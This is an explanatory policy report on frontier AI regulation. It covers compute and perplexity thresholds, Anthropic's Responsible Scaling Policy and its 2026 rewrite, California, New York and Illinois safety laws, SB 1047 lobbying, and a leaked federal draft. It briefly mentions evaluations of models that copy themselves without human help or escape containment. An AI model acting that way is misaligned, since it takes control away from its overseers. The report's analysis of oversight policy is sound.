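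Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that governments had chosen fixed numbers without much scientific support. Her second point fits the history well, at least in the United States, where no official reason for 10²⁶ has come to light. If governments do use thresholds, she suggested, they should adjust the figures over time and combine compute with several other measures in an index.

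In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) discuss Hooker's objections and defend thresholds as a first filter. A company can estimate compute before it trains a model, but it can't test for dangerous abilities until there is a model to test. Compute is also fairly easy to measure, and large training runs cost too much for small firms and most university researchers, so the rules would not apply to them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* likewise describes thresholds as a way to pre-select models for evaluations, reporting and incident monitoring.

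This is a good defence of Biden's reporting rule. If the filter wrongly picked out a harmless model, the developer had to fill in some paperwork, but the rule didn't ban the model. The defence is less convincing for the opposite mistake, because a dangerous model below the threshold never gets the evaluation that would have revealed the danger. European officials can deal with that by designating a smaller model, but California officials can't, although SB 53 requires a state department to review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

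The defence also weakens as the consequences of crossing a threshold become more serious. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns against using compute as a direct input to high-stakes decisions. A rule that banned companies from training models above a fixed amount of compute would use it this way.

### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different metric for limits of this more serious kind. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's scores to start the comparison.

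To calculate perplexity, testers give the model text that it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Averaging over all the tokens gives the loss, L:

L = average of −ln(p)

Perplexity = e^L

If the model gives the right token a probability of ¼ every time, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both. Researchers usually measure them at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

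Perplexity addresses the objection about algorithms because a developer that finds a more efficient way to train will get a lower loss from the same compute, and the perplexity score will reflect that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who thought perplexity was much better than compute alone for this reason.

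Pachocki wanted companies to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some concrete milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his prediction that further transformative capabilities would appear at a log-perplexity, or loss, of about 0.68 to 0.7.

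Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the approach on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman had already written that discussing perplexity could further the goals of what he called the White House Accords, under which the labs had agreed to develop safety standards. If a federal standard later uses perplexity, there will be an unusually clear record that a company proposed it first.

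Loss per token is hard to compare between companies because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 140. The loss per token is 1.0 for the first model and about 0.71 for the second, which makes the second look much better. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a version of the rule that ignored this difference would make Anthropic's models seem closer to the limit. That would have suited OpenAI, but Pachocki had himself listed comparison between labs as a difficulty. Measuring loss per character on the same test text for every company would remove most of the problem.

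A company that wanted to get around the limit would also try to make its model look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to the right token whenever a Z comes up, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might have more trouble with a company that changed its training method for good reasons and got a worse score as a side effect.

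The biggest gap in a perplexity cap is that it doesn't cover improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If the labs had adopted a limit at GPT-4's level in 2023, it would hardly have slowed OpenAI until late 2025. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that when the perplexity of the underlying model stays the same, openly released reasoning models improve about half as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that also holds for the leading labs' closed models, which Ivanov thought far from certain, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

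Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, whose 2020 paper did much to establish compute and loss as measures of progress, called loss an excellent research tool, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's data: GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

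Kaplan also worried that such a limit would give the labs a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, although it brings alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train the next model. Larsen and colleagues had raised the second point two days earlier and still supported the proposal. They wanted the labs to limit research into more efficient pretraining as well, so that a company could not save up its discoveries and use them all at once when the limit rose.

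## How did companies' own safety policies become legal duties?

A compute threshold determines which developers a law covers. Those developers' duties come largely from safety frameworks, which companies first wrote for themselves. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, after a nonprofit suggested the idea. Two years later, California passed a law requiring large developers to have frameworks. In February 2026, eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped the central promise in its own framework.

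### How a framework works

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered models that obviously couldn't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not yet much help to an attacker.

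A model reached ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than it already was with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half the tasks in a test of whether it could gather resources and copy itself without human help. Abilities also counted if a little extra work, costing up to 1% as much as training, could bring them out.

Anthropic could not test a model continuously during training, so it built in a margin. It would test at least every time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. It would also set the warning signs low enough that a model showing none of them was at least a sixfold increase away from ASL-3. If a model trained with effective compute C showed no warning signs, then:

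next test, at 4C or earlier < earliest expected ASL-3 model, at 6C

Each level had its own safeguards. For ASL-3, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them, and could not release the model if expert testers found a risk of catastrophe. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" or delay the release. It had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

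The idea for these policies came from ARC Evals, a team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center that later became the separate nonprofit METR. Anthropic thanks the team in its policy for "substantial advice and collaboration", and wrote in a statement for the Bletchley summit that the Center had "initially suggested" such policies. The policies were meant to speed up work on protections, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone who worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea. A company that had promised not to train a model without certain protections would have a strong reason to build them quickly.

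This is unusually good evidence of where a company got an idea, because the company credited an independent nonprofit rather than itself. Naming the nonprofit may also have made the policy look more credible, but nothing suggests that the credit was false.

### Voluntary promises, 2023 and 2024

Two months before Anthropic published its policy, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect the weights and report publicly on what the models could do. The commitments set no danger levels and no condition for stopping. Anthropic's policy repeats their promise to treat weights as "core intellectual property" with regard to cybersecurity and insider threats, and Anthropic acknowledged the source. But the companies had negotiated the commitments with the White House, so the phrase could have come from one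 of them.

On 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit, the British government published a paper on emerging safety practices. The first was "responsible capability scaling", under which a company should set risk thresholds in advance, decide what safeguards each would require, and prepare to pause if a model crossed a threshold before those safeguards were in place. The paper kept nearly all of the ARC Evals idea, but only as a recommendation. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed it and said all frontier developers should adopt such policies.

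The British paper came out about five weeks after Anthropic's policy and resembles it too closely to be an accident. The nonprofit ARC Evals could easily have been a common source, so officials didn't necessarily get the idea from Anthropic. ARC Evals was working with the British taskforce, and Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board. Anthropic's policy also cites "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States as an influence.

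In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would state what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This restored the stopping rule as a promise, but the companies still chose their own thresholds, and no government could punish a company for breaking it.

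GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that followed Anthropic in publishing a framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the Seoul summit, so Anthropic's example or METR's advocacy better explains those two. The summit probably accounts for several of the others.

### What the laws kept

| Document | Who sets the thresholds? | Must the company stop? | Who checks? | Maximum penalty |
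|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Nobody | No | The companies, with some outside testing | None |
| Anthropic's policy (September 2023) | Anthropic | Yes, if safeguards aren't ready | Mostly Anthropic | None |
| British paper (October 2023) | The company | It should prepare to | The company, ideally with outsiders | None |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | The company | Yes, in extreme cases | The company, which must explain any outside role | None |
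| EU code (July 2025) | The company, for dangers the code lists | Yes, if it finds the risk unacceptable | The EU's AI Office and, usually, outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
| SB 53, California (September 2025) | The company | No | State officials | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York, as agreed with the governor | The company | No | A new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
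| SB 315, Illinois (July 2026) | The company | No | Independent auditors, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU's code is closest to the original idea. A company that signs the safety chapter must describe levels of risk by what its models can do, and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It can't choose which dangers to consider, because the code lists four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Meta refused to sign. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, whether or not they signed. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, three hundred times California's penalty for a single violation.

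California's *SB 53* requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework. In the bill's findings, legislators wrote that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was inconsistent. This is strong evidence that legislators took the idea from companies' existing practice. It isn't evidence that a company asked them to, and a legislative analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source.

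Legislators also changed some of what they borrowed. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, a far lower bar than Anthropic's. A framework must explain how the company sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and handles risks from models that only its own staff use. But the statute doesn't set those thresholds or require the company to stop when a model crosses one.

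Two legislatures had tried to ban the release of dangerous models. California's SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's RAISE Act had a similar ban when the legislature passed it. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the agreement with Governor Hochul removed the ban from the RAISE Act.

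Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and it soon became one. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the laws of California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the result a de facto national standard.

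Illinois added outside checking with the first state law to require an annual independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The state attorney general enforces the law, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the penalties. However, the auditors only check whether a developer complies with its own framework. They don't judge whether its safeguards are good enough, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out in *Show Your Work*.

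### An enforceable promise or a self-written standard?

These laws arguably made companies keep promises they could previously break without legal penalty. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the danger from these lapses to be minimal, which is probably right, but nobody outside the company could have done much if it had been wrong. A state attorney general can now sue a large developer for breaking its own framework, and the developer can't avoid this by abolishing the framework, because the law requires it to have one.

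The less flattering reading is that companies now write the rules that apply to them. Suppose one company promises to test its models every month and misses a month, while another promises "appropriate" testing and tests once a year. The first has broken the law, but the second probably hasn't, even though it tests far less. Lawyers will therefore advise companies to promise less and to word their promises vaguely. NYU Stern's researchers accordingly thought the Illinois audits would work only if developers published concrete frameworks.

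Legislators had a good reason not to write the tests themselves. Experts still disagree about which safety tests are good, and Anthropic abandoned parts of its own scheme within 13 months. It dropped the sixfold margin because it couldn't predict that margin with confidence, and it decided that the self-copying test alone no longer justified stronger safeguards. If California had written the 2023 version into law, it would have been enforcing tests that Anthropic no longer trusted.

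But that doesn't explain the loss of the stopping rule. A ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk doesn't depend on any particular test. Developers could fairly complain that they wouldn't know in advance what a court would find unreasonable, but courts apply that kind of standard to other dangerous products. On when a company must stop, the second reading fits the state laws better. The European code is harder to classify, since it requires the company to stop but lets it decide when the risk is unacceptable.

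### Anthropic rewrites its policy

When Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force. It still described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic had already loosened some details. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below, and that May it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released its first model with ASL-3 protections.

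Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made a much bigger change on 24 February. Duffy and Eadicicco of CNN reported that Anthropic was loosening its core safety principle in response to competition. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

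Anthropic now promises to delay a "highly capable" model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong protections while its own are weaker. It makes no such promise if rivals are close behind and careless, although it said this situation was likely enough to prepare for. It could still choose to pause in that case.

OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025, when it revised its framework to let it adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments too. On balance, it still thought honesty about constraints was better than promises a company wouldn't keep.

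Anthropic did add some commitments to its policy. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it sets itself public safety goals and grades its progress. An outside organisation must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, so the arrangement depended on trust.

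SB 53 did not prevent any of this, because Anthropic had put its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. California could therefore never enforce the company's best-known promise. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, called the compliance framework weaker than the voluntary policy and said it contained no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

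### Amodei's defence and the November threshold

Calvin made that criticism in October 2026 in a list of complaints about Anthropic, and Dario Amodei replied on 21 October. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended both the rewritten policy and the separate compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. He also described a "race to the top", in which a leading company behaves responsibly and others copy it. As an example of a sacrifice Anthropic had made, he said that it had its Mythos-class models in February but kept them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He estimated that this decision gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *"I take responsibility"*).

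The Mythos delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes make a real sacrifice without a fixed rule requiring it. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if waiting meant losing the lead altogether, which is when a binding promise would matter most. A race to the top also requires that other companies can see what they are supposed to copy. The 2023 promise to pause was easy to copy, and the Seoul commitments included a version of it, but a policy of using good judgment is much harder to copy or check.

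A few weeks later the new policy faced its first serious test. One of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research so much that progress doubles. The policy gives the example of a year in which three times more compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms together amount to a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

Anthropic narrowed the threshold in July 2026 by clarifying that it would not be met if AI tools merely made up for a slowdown from other causes. But on 10 November the company told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic had changed the definition to avoid ever meeting the threshold.

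METR, an outside organization, had reached a similar view slightly earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had access to private data and could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to remove confidential information. No state law in force at the time required such a review.

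Under the 2025 policy, crossing a similar threshold would have required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards in place before going further. Under the current policy, a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", which triggers the rules on outside review and the two conditional promises to delay.

On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He still thought that pausing AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law that would go well beyond making companies publish a framework. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside the companies,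 and limit how fast AI could improve itself. That fits the argument behind the February rewrite, since a law would bind Anthropic's competitors too.

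## What do drafts and amendments show about who shaped the bills?

Anthropic began asking legislators for specific wording in 2024, two years before Amodei set out the duties he wanted in a federal law. California's SB 1047 is the best-documented case, because anyone can read the bill from before Anthropic asked for changes, its letter requesting them, and a later version of the bill. The draft Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 got more attention but is weaker evidence of influence, because the main federal bills have since moved away from it on some of the most disputed points.

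### SB 1047 and Anthropic's letter

By July 2024, SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol and give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophic harm. The bill would also have created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and let the attorney general sue a developer for breaking the rules before anyone came to harm. Three advocacy groups sponsored it. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account, suggests that Scott Wiener did more than pass on their ideas, describing him as unusually willing to think outside the box.

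On 23 July Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee, and offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. Anthropic preferred what it called deterrence, in which each company writes its own protocol and faces liability if a poor one contributes to a catastrophe. It didn't want the state to judge safety practices in advance. The committee passed the bill with amendments on 15 August. The table compares the letter's main requests with the amended text.

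| Anthropic's request | Bill after the August amendments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, let the state act only if a company has no protocol, lies about it or creates an imminent catastrophic risk | Most civil penalties require actual harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general can still ask a court to stop a violation | Partly adopted |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in deciding whether a developer took reasonable care | The quality of the protocol is one of the listed factors | Adopted |
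| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | No Division; an existing state agency and a board within it take over some of its work | Adopted |
| Remove criminal penalties for false statements | Civil penalties only | Adopted |
| Drop the duty on cloud companies to check customers who buy large amounts of compute | The duty stays | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only if they report false statements or breaches of the protocol | The bill still protects employees who report an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even without a breach | Refused |

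Anthropic therefore got three of these six requests in full and one in part. Wiener's July text had granted none of them, which makes the later changes stronger evidence of Anthropic's influence. The partly adopted request probably mattered most, because it determined when the state could act. Relying on liability has a weakness, as Shavell pointed out, because the threat of a lawsuit deters a company much less when the harm could exceed everything it owns.

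Wiener confirmed the connection at the time, saying that the amendments addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". But as "many others" suggests, plenty of opponents had attacked the Division and the criminal penalties, so legislators might have removed both without Anthropic's letter. The clause on the quality of the protocol is better evidence of Anthropic's influence because it is more distinctive. Other amendments addressed other critics' concerns. One exempted developers who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training) an existing model, which mainly helped startups that build on open models.

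Hank Dempsey, who handled state policy at Anthropic, signed the July letter, but Amodei said in a post on 7 December 2026 that he wrote most of it himself. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) contains the full post in Chinese translation. Amodei recalled spending hours a day on the bill for several weeks. He said he drafted several alternative structures for it, discussed them with Wiener's team and worked with Anthropic's lawyers to turn one into formal text. If that is right, SB 1047 is the clearest case here of a chief executive personally shaping a bill. Amodei was recalling events from two years earlier and defending his record, but the letter and the amendments fit his account well.

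He said he had concluded that the bill would almost certainly be vetoed unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and that all of them hated it. (He didn't count Anthropic, which then had about 500 employees, as large.) So he asked the other companies what worried them and tried to persuade them, and he believes he nearly succeeded. An investor he didn't name demanded that Anthropic oppose the bill outright and made what Amodei described as extreme, mafia-style threats.

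On 21 August, after the amendments, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", adding that Anthropic was not certain of this. He later said that he had also phoned Newsom to repeat the point.

### OpenAI's opposition and the veto

OpenAI came out against the bill the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 would slow innovation and could drive engineers and companies out of California, and that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised any provision of the bill, and that leaving California would not help a company, because the law would cover anyone who did business in the state. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, some from companies lobbying against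 it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. That was the outcome OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted, but his veto message doesn't adopt OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people would use a model in high-risk settings.

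This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which focuses even more on large developers because of its revenue test. The two bills differed mainly in what they required of those developers, since SB 53 had no ban on releasing dangerous models. Less than two weeks before the veto, Newsom had also said he was worried about a "chilling effect" on open-source developers, a complaint that came more from investors, academics and Meta than from OpenAI. The industry's opposition probably influenced him, but the public record doesn't show which company or argument influenced him most.

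### SB 53: who asked for what

In early 2025 Wiener's new bill, SB 53, dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On 9 July he added a duty to publish safety frameworks, two days after Anthropic published a transparency proposal with much the same core. The timing is weak evidence that Anthropic shaped the amendment, because both may well have drawn on the expert report that Newsom had commissioned, which came out in June. Wiener said he was following the report's experts, and Anthropic could have read it too.

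Amodei claims a larger role for Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's translation, he said that the company had written an earlier and stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to SB 53, and that Wiener then had to compromise so that at least one other large company would be neutral. Outsiders can't check which of the draft's clauses survived without seeing it, and a dated copy would largely settle the matter. The claim also helps Amodei's case, since he was answering people who accuse Anthropic of settling for a weak law.

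OpenAI's request is easier to trace. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European code of practice or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law includes a small part of this, allowing a state office to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's if they are about as strict or stricter. The law doesn't extend this to safety frameworks, and signing the European code doesn't count.

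Legislators made several other changes late in the process, most of which lightened the companies' duties. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and added the revenue test. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that they also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers. The final law mostly protects employees whose job involves managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem by chance may have no protection. Anthropic had asked for narrower whistleblower protection in 2024, and Wiener had refused. But nothing public shows that Anthropic asked again in 2025, and every AI company had the same interest, so the similarity between its request and the final law doesn't show that Anthropic influenced the change.

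### The RAISE Act moves towards California's law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before Wiener added frameworks to SB 53. A California State Senate press release describes New York as having built on SB 53, but that can be true only of the later version, which Governor Hochul negotiated with the bill's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, before signing it in December.

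| | RAISE Act, as passed | SB 53, as signed | RAISE Act, as agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| New state office for AI | None | None | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

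Anthropic took no official position on the bill in June, but its co-founder Jack Clark said that the bill was too broad and that multimillion-dollar fines for technical breaches could hurt smaller companies. Gounardes replied that the sponsors had written it to exclude small companies. The maximum fine for a first violation then fell by 90%, to the same amount as in California's SB 53. Hochul had reportedly proposed replacing nearly all of the bill with SB 53's text, so the lower fine may have come from that law rather than from Clark's criticism.

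The companies' influence on New York's bill probably came largely through California's SB 53. They got much of what they had won there a second time, without having to negotiate it line by line. They also had a general reason to want matching laws, which cost less to follow than two different ones. New York's sponsors still kept the 72-hour deadline and gained a dedicated office.

By 2026 the labs were openly taking different sides on state bills. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that the two companies were backing opposing bills on liability for catastrophes caused by AI. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes the companies' disagreement over a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would make big developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months.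 Amodei said in December that Anthropic had pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Massachusetts, Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana, and had played a key role in the Illinois law. The split in Massachusetts gives his account some support and makes it difficult to treat "the industry" as one lobby.

### The FRONTIER Act before the leak

When Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act in June 2026, its frontier provisions already went further than California's law. According to ArcaMax, large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed through CAISI, to check twice a year that they were following the bill and that their safety framework was adequate. The adequacy check goes beyond Illinois's audits, which cover only whether a company follows its own framework, however weak. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, so a breach that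 lasted 30 days could cost $30 million. California might count the same breach as one violation and fine the company $1 million.

In exchange, the bill would override state laws on AI development for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the override. DLA Piper explains that it would leave in place state rules on what happens after deployment, such as laws on companion chatbots. The override might still displace the frontier laws. LawAI called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but said Congress shouldn't pass it as written. It wanted a narrower override and somewhat stronger federal powers.

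The idea of licensed private inspectors closely resembles a 2019 proposal by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Their paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed that private regulators compete for the companies' business, while the government licensed these regulators and set the outcomes they had to achieve. Clark later co-founded Anthropic. Hadfield and others have promoted the idea since, so Obernolte and Trahan need not have got it from a company.

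### What Anthropic's draft said

The bill that Politico published on 16 October relied on outside evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act then did, but it did not include the Act's licence (Hashim and Stanciuc).

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Need a licence and must meet standards |
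| Blocking a model | Commerce must persuade a federal court that a catastrophe is imminent | Easier, in Hashim's view |
| Preemption | Overrides the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides much the same laws, but doesn't stop states from suspending a model |
| Company security, models that escape containment, AI that automates AI research | Stronger provisions | Weaker provisions |
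| Later updating | Commerce can never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe | Licensing gives officials a way to tighten the standards for evaluators |

A lab could pay its own evaluator, provided the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The payment rule removes only the most obvious conflict of interest, because a lab could still pay a demanding evaluator in full and hire a more lenient one the next year. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Licensing lets officials remove firms that weaken their audits to win business, although the pressure to do so remains.

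The rules on blocking a model drew some of the angriest criticism. Commerce would have to make its own case in court, separate from anything an evaluator had said, and the judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. He thought the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is under existing law.

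Hashim's most damaging criticism was that the rules couldn't adapt. The draft overrode state laws and gave Commerce no power to write standards. Any stronger rule would therefore need another act of Congress, even though Clark had recently said that AI might be fully able to improve itself by 2027. A weak law is at least a start if an agency can tighten it, but one that also stops the states from acting can leave the public with less protection than before.

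Hashim credited the draft with "meaningful improvements" over the FRONTIER Act on security, containment and automated research, areas where a frontier lab has more experience than a congressional office. These stronger parts set requirements for developers that the company would have had to follow itself, so the draft did more than offer ways to escape regulation. But its weaker parts limited what anyone else could do if a developer got it wrong.

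The critics attributed this pattern to Anthropic's fear of the government. Hashim described the company as protecting itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic feared officials enforcing rules against it more than it worried about whether they could enforce rules against everyone. Gold (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that a lab long seen as the promoter of safety was now on the defensive.

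### Should a court decide first?

Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. He said that courts should be able to act quickly in an emergency, but that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. He conceded that the bar for using it could not be so high that the government never did. He also said the draft left the government's other national security powers in place. Stanciuc reports that the draft barred every other agency and official from suspending a model. Both accounts can be right only if the draft exempted those national security powers from the ban.

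Mowshowitz objected that mistakes with frontier AI can be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He thought it could already do this in practice, as it had with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but only in an improvised way that damaged relations with American allies. He wanted a formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court.

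The draft let the government act faster than some critics implied. Mowshowitz himself noted that Commerce could get a temporary restraining order without warning the company, although he called this a fig leaf. But officials would also need evidence before they went to court, and much of it would come from an evaluator the lab had chosen.

Amodei defended the court requirement in his December post on different grounds. He argued that having to justify its decisions to a judge makes an agency more rigorous, and that an agency free to block models as it likes may never develop a disciplined way of deciding and may end up approving more than it should. That is plausible, but it supports Mowshowitz's version about as well as Anthropic's, because officials would still have to defend their decision to a judge if a company could appeal the next day. The disagreement is about whether a possibly dangerous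 model stays in use while the judge decides, and Amodei's argument doesn't address that.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Cimino said this threshold was "pulled directly from existing standards in California law". The numbers match, and earlier bills show how California arrived at them.

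| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million |
| SB 53, early 2025 version | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
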